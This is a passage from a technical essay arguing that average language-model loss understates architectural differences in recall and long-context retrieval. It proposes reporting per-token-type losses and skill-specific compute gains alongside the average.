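The questions are mostly short and mainly test what the model learned in training. None of the nine sets requires finding a fact in a long document, copying a passage or inferring a new rule from many examples. Varying the training context from 1,024 to 3,076 tokens had almost no effect on the curves, but few of these questions would need a context anywhere near that long.

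Even if some answers depended on recall, poor recall would barely change the average loss. Suppose 2% of answer tokens complete a rare word pair from the question, and a fixed-state model has 0.66 nats higher loss on those tokens, as RWKV did in *Zoology*. Its average task loss would rise by only 0.013 nats, less than a tenth of the largest difference between Llama and Mamba in the table above. The actual effect would probably be even smaller, because fixed-state models recall much better over short distances.

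Loss on a task's answers can also fall while accuracy stays at chance. The Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu never scored above chance on ARC-Challenge, although their losses on its answers fell along the predicted curve. A model can learn what answers to science questions usually look like, which raises the probability of the correct answer, without learning to prefer it to the wrong ones. Two architectures that both score at chance may have the same loss and still differ once they begin to learn the task.

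Mayilvahanan and colleagues argue that, given the range of models they tested, other architectures are unlikely to change the curves much. That is reasonable for short questions about knowledge and common sense, on which Allen-Zhu's matched pair of larger models did about equally well. But those two models differed widely in how well they used facts scattered through unrelated text. A single curve relating loss to performance would therefore describe both models on the standard tests but not on this task.

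### Equal loss and unequal scores after fine-tuning

Earlier experiments found large differences in task performance between architectures at equal loss. For *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022), Google researchers trained more than 100 models with ten kinds of architecture on C4, then fine-tuned them on the SQuAD reading test and two larger collections of language tests, GLUE and SuperGLUE. The table pairs transformers with other models that had nearly the same loss before fine-tuning.

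| Model | Parameters | Loss | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16 million | 2.47 | 69.3 | 56.9 | 73.6 |
| Performer (linear attention) | 61 million | 2.44 | 57.8 | 51.1 | 31.1 |
| Transformer | 223 million | 1.75 | 83.8 | 74.0 | 86.3 |
| Lightweight convolution | 2.3 billion | 1.75 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 72.9 |
| Transformer | 738 million | 1.61 | 86.4 | 78.3 | 88.6 |
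| MLP-Mixer | 2.9 billion | 1.61 | 57.3 | 58.9 | 65.7 |

The transformer did better in every pair, although it was always the smaller model. The Performer, the closest of the other three to a modern fixed-state model, trailed by 42.5 points on SQuAD but only 11.5 on GLUE, as one would expect of a model that has trouble retrieving from the text. Poor retrieval can't be the whole explanation, because the convolutional model's deficits were much more even, between 10 and 13 points, and the MLP-Mixer did worst on GLUE. Tay and colleagues suggest that SuperGLUE often requires comparing one part of the input with another, which convolutions handle poorly.

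Tay and colleagues also found that architectures differed in how much their fine-tuned scores rose as pre-training loss improved. A straight line fitted to each architecture's results had a slope of 0.49 for the transformer, 0.48 for the convolutional model, 0.24 for the Performer and about zero for the MLP-Mixer. The convolutional model's scores improved about as fast as the transformer's but from a lower level.

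These results do not contradict those for Llama and Mamba, because the experiments differ. Tay and colleagues used encoder-decoder models, fine-tuned them before testing, and chose architectures that are mostly weaker than Mamba. Fine-tuning can itself introduce differences, as Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*.

Liu and colleagues trained models to fill in hidden words in artificial text, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. For text generated by a random grammar, this minimum was 3.196 nats. A normally trained transformer with 235 million parameters reached 3.204. A second transformer of the same size, trained with an added objective designed to make its internal vectors less useful for later tasks, reached 3.206. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal vectors to identify parts of a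 sentence's grammatical structure. On one such task, accuracy was 89.9% with the normal model's vectors and 83.1% with the second model's. It was only 71.2% with the exact word probabilities, even though those probabilities have the lowest possible loss.

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to flatness, which is how little the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that ordinary training keeps moving toward flatter solutions after the loss has stopped falling. In another test of the same two kinds of transformer, the flatter one was 5.5 points more accurate.

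This problem differs from weak recall. Near the minimum loss, both models gave almost the same probabilities to every word and differed only in how useful their internal vectors were for further training. The fixed-state models discussed earlier predict certain tokens less accurately, so their weakness is apparent without further training. Du and colleagues also object that large language models are far from their minimum possible loss and that people usually prompt them instead of fine-tuning them.

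There is less evidence about in-context learning. Liu and colleagues cite work by Xie and colleagues in which larger models learned better in context than smaller ones with similar perplexity. Du and colleagues cite Shin and colleagues, who found that when the training text changed, low perplexity did not always come with good in-context learning. Both findings are reasons not to infer in-context learning ability from loss alone, though neither is about fixed-state models.

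### Perplexity on long texts

Perplexity can also miss differences in how well models handle long inputs. *Giraffe* (2023) reports that perplexity rose sharply once a text exceeded the length a model could handle, but was less sensitive than a retrieval test to declines in performance within that length. The two measures ranked the models differently. In *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024), Llama 2, which can use only 4,096 tokens of context, had about the same perplexity as models built for much longer contexts.

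In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) attributed the weak link between perplexity and long-context performance to averaging over all tokens. In their test, the model had to find a number on a particular line of a long prompt and answer in a full sentence. Perplexity on the number closely tracked accuracy as the prompt length varied from about 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, but perplexity on the rest of the answer did not, since those words follow from the question.

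Ordinary documents have no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues looked for tokens that a strong reference model predicts much better with the full context than with only the most recent part of it. For each token $x_i$ they calculated

$$\Delta_i = \ln p_{\text{ref}}(x_i \mid \text{full context}) - \ln p_{\text{ref}}(x_i \mid \text{recent context})$$

They kept a token if $\Delta_i$ was large and its probability with the full context was also reasonably high, which excludes tokens that are hard to predict in any case. These two criteria identified the answer tokens in the line-finding test with 98.2% accuracy. LongPPL is the evaluated model's perplexity on the selected tokens alone. (Lindqvist and Orvieto weighted their training tokens by the same kind of difference, but used the model in training instead of a separate reference model.)

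Across a set of language models, LongPPL measured on government reports correlated at −0.96 with scores on LongBench, a collection of long-context tasks. The correlation is negative because lower perplexity is better. Ordinary perplexity on the same reports barely correlated with the scores.

Later studies show that this measure uses few tokens. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026), a token counts if adding the distant context to the most recent 4,096 tokens makes it at least 7.4 times as probable and raises its probability to at least 13.5%. Only 1.42% of the tokens in 10,000 sequences from the government reports qualified.

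LongPPL has weaknesses as a way of comparing architectures. The number of selected tokens ranged from 6 to 7,127 per sequence in that study, so a few repetitive documents can have a large influence on the score. The reference models have also been transformers, so the measure includes only distant information that a transformer can use and would miss any other kind that a recurrent model used well.

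In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used LongPPL to test whether models with equal loss also do equally well on long contexts. They compared a transformer with six hybrids that alternated full softmax attention layers with either recurrent layers (such as Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet) or layers whose attention was limited to the most recent 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens. They trained models with 15 to 104 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on 100 to 1,000 tokens per parameter.

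All seven architectures had almost the same ordinary loss curves. But after little training, their LongPPL differed widely, and the hybrid with the 2,048-token window did worst. The differences shrank with more training, and the hybrids eventually approached the transformer's level. Qiao and colleagues think a large window slows the learning of long-range retrieval because the model can already predict most tokens from nearby text, so training does little to make the full-attention layers use more distant text.

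Restricting the trained hybrids' full-attention layers to about 2,048 tokens of context made LongPPL much worse, while the same restriction on their recurrent or windowed layers made little difference. The hybrids therefore probably converged because they all had the same full-attention layers to do the retrieval. This gives no reason to expect that a model without attention would catch up with enough training.

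### When loss is a sufficient summary

When a given architecture trains on a given body of text, its losses on different kinds of token tend to fall together in a consistent pattern. The average loss can therefore predict each separate loss, and any task score that depends on one of them. This is why average loss predicts task performance so well for the transformers that Du and colleagues trained.

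Models with different architectures or training text can have the same average loss but different losses on particular tokens. Average loss is therefore enough to compare them on a task only if models with equal average loss also have equal loss on the tokens that matter for that task. This seems to hold for Llama and Mamba on short questions about knowledge and common sense, provided that they were trained on the same text. It does not hold for recall over long distances, which needs a separate measurement, such as the loss on AR-hits or a retrieval test with competing facts.

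Two models would have to perform similarly at recall if both came close enough to the lowest possible loss. Suppose that 2% of the positions in a text call for recall and that a model's average loss is 0.01 nats above the minimum. No position can have an expected loss below its own minimum, so the average excess on the recall positions is at most 0.5 nats, even if all of the excess falls there. With an overall average excess of 0.1 nats, the limit would be 5 nats, which allows for almost complete failure at recall. Nobody knows the minimum for real text, but large language models are probably too far above it for such a limit to rule out the recall deficits that researchers have measured.

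## What loss-based estimates of algorithmic progress count and miss

Most estimates of how fast language-model training has improved measure the improvement by average loss. In these estimates, the switch from LSTMs to transformers is one of the largest gains, but average loss predicts recall less well across architectures than within one.

### A fit to published perplexities

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected the perplexities of 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, measured on Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters $N$, its number of training tokens $D$ and its publication year $Y$:

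$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a\,(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b\,(Y-Y_0)}$$

The exponential factors represent better algorithms, which make each parameter and token more effective every year. According to the fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend amounts to a factor of about 22,000.

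To estimate how much the transformer contributed, Ho and colleagues multiplied the loss formula by a constant below 1 for transformers only. The best fit lowered the predicted loss by 4.6%, which is equivalent to using 7.2 times as much compute, with a confidence interval of 3.3 to 45.7.

A 4.6% difference in loss corresponds to a factor of seven in compute because loss falls slowly as compute grows. The two figures imply the fitted loss falls by only about 1.6% each time compute doubles. With the steeper rate that Kaplan and colleagues measured, the same 4.6% would correspond to a factor of about 2.6. The estimate therefore depends as much on the conversion rate as on the difference between the architectures.

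The formula also lets the transformer's gain vary only slightly with scale, because it uses the same constant for large and small models. The estimated gain is 6.6 at 10²² operations and 7.2 at 10²⁵.

Ho and colleagues chose perplexity because many papers report it and it fits directly into existing scaling laws. They did not control for context length, and they warn that tests with more than 1,000 tokens of context might show a larger benefit from transformers. They roughly estimate that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts was 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. They also left out models with a cache or a retrieval mechanism, including recurrent models like the one Khandelwal and colleagues equipped to look up distant words.

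### Training both architectures afresh

A statistical fit to other people's results can't fully separate better algorithms from larger budgets, because the two grew together. Gundlach and colleagues instead trained LSTMs and transformers themselves, on the same web text and with the same tokenizer. The transformers had up to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs up to 20.5 million. For each architecture they fitted

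$$L = 1.9 + A\,C^{-a}$$

to the lowest loss reached at each level of compute $C$, where 1.9 nats is their estimate of the loss that no model can remove.

| Architecture | $A$ | $a$ |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Transformer with early design choices | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Transformer with modern design choices | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The two transformers have similar exponents, so the modern version's advantage stays small at every scale. The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower, so it falls further behind as compute grows. It needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4 nats.

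The factor of 29 probably already involves some extrapolation. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the largest LSTM used about 10¹⁷ operations, and the fitted curve reaches 4.4 nats only at several times that amount. Both thresholds also correspond to very weak models, with perplexities of about 200 (5.3 nats) and 81 (4.4 nats), so the comparison gives no direct evidence about models good enough to answer questions about a text.

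Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for the compute budgets of 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to transformers gives a 352-fold gain if developers follow Kaplan and colleagues' advice to spend extra compute mostly on more parameters. Later research found that parameters and data should grow equally, which multiplies the gain by a further 3.7.

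The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, so small errors in the exponents can greatly change the estimate. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in each direction, holding the fitted loss at 10¹⁶ operations constant. Their estimate of the total gain from all innovations, originally 3,360, then ranged from 485 to 35,860. They found little earlier work on how LSTMs scale and acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap.

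Ho's estimate for a similar budget is 6.6, with an upper limit of 28. Much of the disagreement comes from the assumptions, since one formula keeps the gain nearly constant and the other lets it grow with scale. (Gundlach and colleagues write that Ho and colleagues attribute a gain of 60 to the transformer. That appears to be the factor of 61 that Ho and colleagues cite from earlier work on machine translation, and not their own estimate.)

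Multiplying separate gains doesn't reliably give the combined gain either. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains from individual changes between the LSTM and the modern transformer. The product of those gains is 21.7, but the combined gain at the same loss was 7.9. They suggest that a component can do worse in a system designed without it than in its original setting, which exaggerates the value of its replacement.

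### Whose budget, and compared with what

A statement such as "352 at 2023 compute" is ambiguous when the gain changes with scale. The two architectures use different amounts of compute to reach the same loss, and either could be the one with the 2023 budget.

On the fitted curves, the compute ratio between an LSTM and the early-style transformer changes by a factor of six depending on which model's budget is fixed at 1.3 × 10²² operations. If the transformer has that budget, an LSTM needs about 1,400 times as many operations to match it. If the LSTM has it, the transformer needs about 1/230 as many. Both ratios are correct. The published figures are close to the first, since 352 × 3.7 is about 1,300.

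The choice of reference also determines how fast progress appears to be. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which send each token through only some of their parameters. They credit these models with a constant gain of 2 over ordinary transformers. Relative to LSTMs, however, the gain grows by about 63% a year, only because each model has a larger budget than the last.

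Gains can also shrink with scale. Allen-Zhu measured how many training tokens Canon layers save a fixed-state model in reaching a given MMLU score. For gated linear attention, the saving was 62% at 1.3 billion parameters, 40% at 3 billion and 24% at 8 billion. These savings are equivalent to efficiency gains of about 2.6, 1.7 and 1.3 times, so a test of only the smallest model would have overstated the gain at 8 billion parameters by a factor of about two.

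### What short contexts leave out

Gundlach and colleagues trained on sequences of 128 tokens, so predictions were based on an average of about 64 earlier tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found the smallest difference between LSTMs and transformers at these early positions. In a context of 4,096 tokens, 97% of the predictions come after position 128, and a test with 128-token sequences includes none of them.

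The two architectures in the earlier example differ by 0.2 nats only after the first 100 tokens, so their average difference on 128-token sequences would be 0.2 × 28/128, or about 0.044 nats. That corresponds to a gain of about 1.3, compared with 3.2 for 1,000-token texts.

To limit computation when training the LSTMs, Gundlach and colleagues also followed a common practice and carried the training signal from each error back at most 32 tokens. Training this way does not directly reward a model for storing a fact longer than that. This may have made the LSTMs worse than they needed to be, which would exaggerate the transformer's gain, whereas the short sequences probably understate it. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

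So the figures of 7.9 and 29 mostly reflect how well the architectures use the last few dozen tokens. They can't include much of the transformer's advantage at retrieving a name from several pages earlier, because the sequences were less than a page long.

### How little recall weighs in an average

Recall also has little weight in an average over all tokens, so longer contexts would not solve the problem. The deficit on AR-hits added only 0.002 nats to the average loss of Lindqvist and Orvieto's KDA model. At Kaplan and colleagues' conversion rate, removing the deficit would lower the loss by less than a 2% increase in compute would.

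KDA did worst on AR-hits 512 or more tokens back, which make up only 0.3% of the tokens. Completely fixing its distant recall and changing nothing else would raise its compute-equivalent gain by less than 1%. Training with a different random seed can easily make a larger difference.

In the Pile, where AR-hits were more common, RWKV's deficit on them was equivalent to a factor of about 1.45 in compute. Loss-based gains therefore include recall, but its weight depends on how often the test text repeats rare word pairs. That frequency may not match how often people ask a model to find something in a document.

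### Solving for equal skill

A skill-specific gain compares the compute needed for equal scores instead of equal loss. If architecture A needs compute $C_A(s)$ to reach a score $s$ and architecture B needs $C_B(s)$, the gain of B over A at that score is

$$G(s) = \frac{C_A(s)}{C_B(s)}$$

A value above 1 means that B is more efficient.

**A recurrent model ahead on loss and behind on recall.** Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-parameter variant of Gated DeltaNet, without Canon layers, had lower perplexity on Wikipedia articles than the plain transformer of the same size. We can use the plain transformers with 3 and 8 billion parameters to estimate how large a transformer would have to be to match the recurrent model on each measure. All the models trained on 1 trillion tokens, so compute is roughly proportional to size. The last column assumes that a score, or the logarithm of perplexity, changes linearly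 with the logarithm of compute.

| Measure | Transformer, 3 billion | Transformer, 8 billion | Recurrent model, 8 billion | Gain of the recurrent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, Wikipedia articles | 11.45 | 9.60 | 9.38 | 1.1 |
| Average of 13 standard tests | 62.3 | 66.9 | 68.0 | 1.3 |
| MMLU | 53.2 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 1.4 |
| Questions about a supplied text (JRT) | 58.1 | 64.7 | 61.3 | 0.6 |
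| Facts scattered through unrelated text (BabiLong) | 42.4 | 51.3 | 42.7 | 0.4 |

On JRT, for example, the recurrent model's score of 61.3 is a little less than halfway between the two transformers' scores. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale, this matches a transformer with about 4.8 billion parameters, or 0.6 times 8 billion. On BabiLong, the recurrent model did about as well as a transformer with 3 billion parameters.

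So the recurrent architecture is slightly more efficient by perplexity and considerably less efficient by the two tests that require using a text. These values are rough because they rest on two transformer sizes, one random seed and the best of two or three learning rates. The gain of 1.1 could easily be 1, which would mean no gain. The BabiLong scores are noisy too, but the recurrent model trailed the transformer of the same size by 8.6 points.

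In *Zoology*, as calculated earlier, the transformer's gain over Hyena on AR-hits was more than a factor of 100 in compute. The gain measured by overall loss was much smaller. At around 360 million parameters, the transformer's loss was 2.25 nats and Hyena's was 2.31. The transformer's own loss fell by 0.15 nats between 125 million and 360 million parameters, with the number of training tokens unchanged. At that rate, the 0.06-nat difference is worth a factor of about 1.5 in compute. This figure alone would suggest that Hyena could catch up with about 50% more compute, but even a hundredfold increase was not enough for it to catch up on recall.

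In Allen-Zhu's birth-year test with 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, no fixed-state model came within 20 points of the 8-billion-parameter transformers, and the largest fixed-state models did no better than the best of the smaller ones. Because no amount of compute in the tested range gives equal scores, the transformer's compute gain on this test can't be calculated from these results.

This doesn't prove that the gain is infinite. Differences in training context length may hide a benefit of size, and all the fixed-state models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the experiment can't show the effect of more data.

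With only 500 tokens of unrelated text, the fixed-state models did improve with size, so there is probably a finite gain at that length. An estimate of a skill-specific gain therefore needs to specify both the length of the unrelated text and the score.

### The efficiency of Olmo Hybrid

Developers of new architectures make the same kind of estimate. Merrill and colleagues report that Olmo Hybrid reached the same loss on web text as Olmo 3 with 35% fewer training tokens, and the same MMLU score with 49% fewer. Since the two models need about the same compute per token, Olmo Hybrid's compute efficiency was higher by factors of about 1.5 and 2.0.

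The claim rests on loss and on an exam that mainly tests knowledge. After pretraining, Olmo Hybrid also did better than Olmo 3 on mathematics but worse on code, where it scored 17.1 against 19.6, so its gain on code was below 1 at that stage. After further training on selected data, it scored higher than Olmo 3 on code.

To predict how the advantage changes with scale, Merrill and colleagues trained a transformer, a hybrid and a purely recurrent Gated DeltaNet model at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters. They measured the average loss on 11 kinds of text and fitted

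$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

for each architecture. When they fixed both exponents at 0.22, the hybrid's $B$ was 83.7 and the transformer's 94.9. They write that reducing $B$ by some factor reduces the data needed by the same factor, but this is incorrect. To keep $B/D^{\beta}$ the same, $D$ has to change by the factor raised to the power $1/\beta$. A difference of 13% in $B$ therefore means that the hybrid needs about 1.8 times fewer tokens, if the other terms are equal.

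Their projections, which use separate exponents for each architecture, are consistent with this. They project that a transformer needs 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid to reach the same loss at 1 billion parameters, and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion. But the uncertainty is large. At 10²² operations, the hybrid's projected loss is 0.042 nats lower, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from 0.14 in the hybrid's favor to 0.06 in the transformer's. When they checked the transformer's formula against the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the prediction was off by 0.03 nats, nearly as much as the projected difference.

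The purely recurrent model shows more clearly what a comparison by loss leaves out. At 1 billion parameters it needs more tokens than the transformer to reach the same loss, but at 70 billion it is projected to need about 1.7 times fewer, close to the hybrid's 1.9. Yet Li and Merrill found that at 1 billion parameters the recurrent model was consistently worse than the hybrid at continuing repeated sequences. The projection doesn't show whether that deficit would persist at 70 billion, so it isn't enough to conclude that large models hardly need attention.

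Whether Olmo 3 or Olmo Hybrid does better on the RULER retrieval tests depends on the length of the text. After both models had further training on long texts with the same method, Olmo 3 scored 95.8 at about 4,000 tokens and Olmo Hybrid scored 92.8. At 64,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored 70.9 and Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9, or 85.0 with another context-extension method.

Three quarters of Olmo 3's layers, however, can attend only to a window of recent tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces those layers with recurrent ones and keeps attention in the remaining quarter. Both models therefore have similar means of retrieving distant text, which helps explain why the hybrid's lower loss doesn't come with a collapse in recall.

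### Defences of a single number

A single number may be good enough for changes within the transformer, which account for most changes since 2017. Du and colleagues' results support this, because the scores of their transformers followed loss closely. But this reasoning does not cover the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which by Gundlach and colleagues' accounting makes up 72% of the gains they could explain at 2023 budgets, measured on a logarithmic scale.

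Changes within the transformer can also affect skills unequally. In Allen-Zhu's 1.3-billion-parameter transformer, Canon layers and the accompanying change to the positional encoding lowered perplexity from 13.67 to 13.17, a gain of about 1.2 by the method used in the table above. The gain was about 2 on JRT and about 3 on BabiLong, where the score rose from 36.0 to 45.3. At 8 billion parameters, the gains were 1.3 on perplexity, 1.0 on JRT and 1.6 on BabiLong. The differences are partly due to noise in the tests, but they give little support to the idea that a single multiplier describes the change.

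A more practical defence is that developers who want a fixed state can build hybrids, which mostly keep the transformer's recall. Waleffe and colleagues' hybrid even did better than their transformer on long-context tasks. Average loss may therefore mislead very little when comparing a transformer with a good hybrid. It is less useful for deciding how much attention the hybrid needs. After little training, Qiao and colleagues' hybrids had nearly the same loss but still differed widely in their ability to use distant text. A developer who kept removing attention layers until the loss rose might remove too many.

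Targeted training could also close the gap with little extra compute, in which case there would be little reason to count it. This does seem possible for part of the gap. When Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated stretches of text late in KDA's training, its accuracy at extracting facts from documents rose by about half. Loss also rose slightly, and by Kaplan and colleagues' conversion rate, making up for that would take about 11% more compute. But the standard transformer was still far ahead, and it improved with similar training too. It therefore makes sense to calculate the skill-specific gain with targeted training included, and to count the extra compute it requires.

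Benchmark scores can replace loss in these estimates. Allen-Zhu measured the savings from Canon layers on MMLU because pretraining loss averages over a whole corpus and doesn't measure any particular skill. However, MMLU scores fluctuated by 2 to 3 points between checkpoints, so he had to smooth them. The choice of benchmark matters more than the decision to use one. In the comparison of the transformer with the Gated DeltaNet variant, the gains on MMLU and the 13 standard tests differed more from the recall gains than the perplexity gain did, so an estimate based on those tests would have made the recurrent model look even better than a loss-based one.

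### What to report beside the average

Loss is still worth reporting. It is precise and cheap, and it changes smoothly enough to extrapolate, whereas a test score may stay at chance until a model is quite large. A comparison of architectures would be more informative if it also included:

- the context lengths used in training and testing, and the average loss at each position in the context
- the loss on AR-hits, grouped by distance, and on repeated five-token sequences, beside the loss on all other tokens
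- accuracy at retrieving one of several similar facts at stated lengths, such as 500, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens

Li and Merrill recommend reporting loss separately for each type of token during architecture experiments, which takes almost no extra computation. They found that this can also make an architecture's advantage easier to see. The largest difference between their 1-billion-parameter transformer and hybrid was about 0.06 nats over all tokens, but about 0.12 nats on content words that did not continue a repeated sequence.

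Retrieval needs its own test because predicting single tokens better doesn't guarantee a correct answer. A test like Allen-Zhu's birth-year questions takes very little work compared with training a model. Copying and learning from examples would need further tests, since neither an AR-hit loss nor a retrieval score measures them directly.

Researchers could then report each of these results as a gain over a named reference model at a stated budget, with an entry such as "not reached within 8 billion parameters" where no finite value exists. People who need one number could still combine the gains, but they would have to choose the weights openly instead of letting the frequencies of different tokens in the test text determine them.

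Past progress on recall can be measured only in part. Ho and colleagues could use hundreds of old models because papers had published their perplexities, but few of those papers include a comparable recall test. Retraining old architectures, as Gundlach and colleagues did, avoids that problem. The same kind of experiment, with larger models and sequences of several thousand tokens, could measure the transformer's gain over the LSTM on recall as well as on loss.
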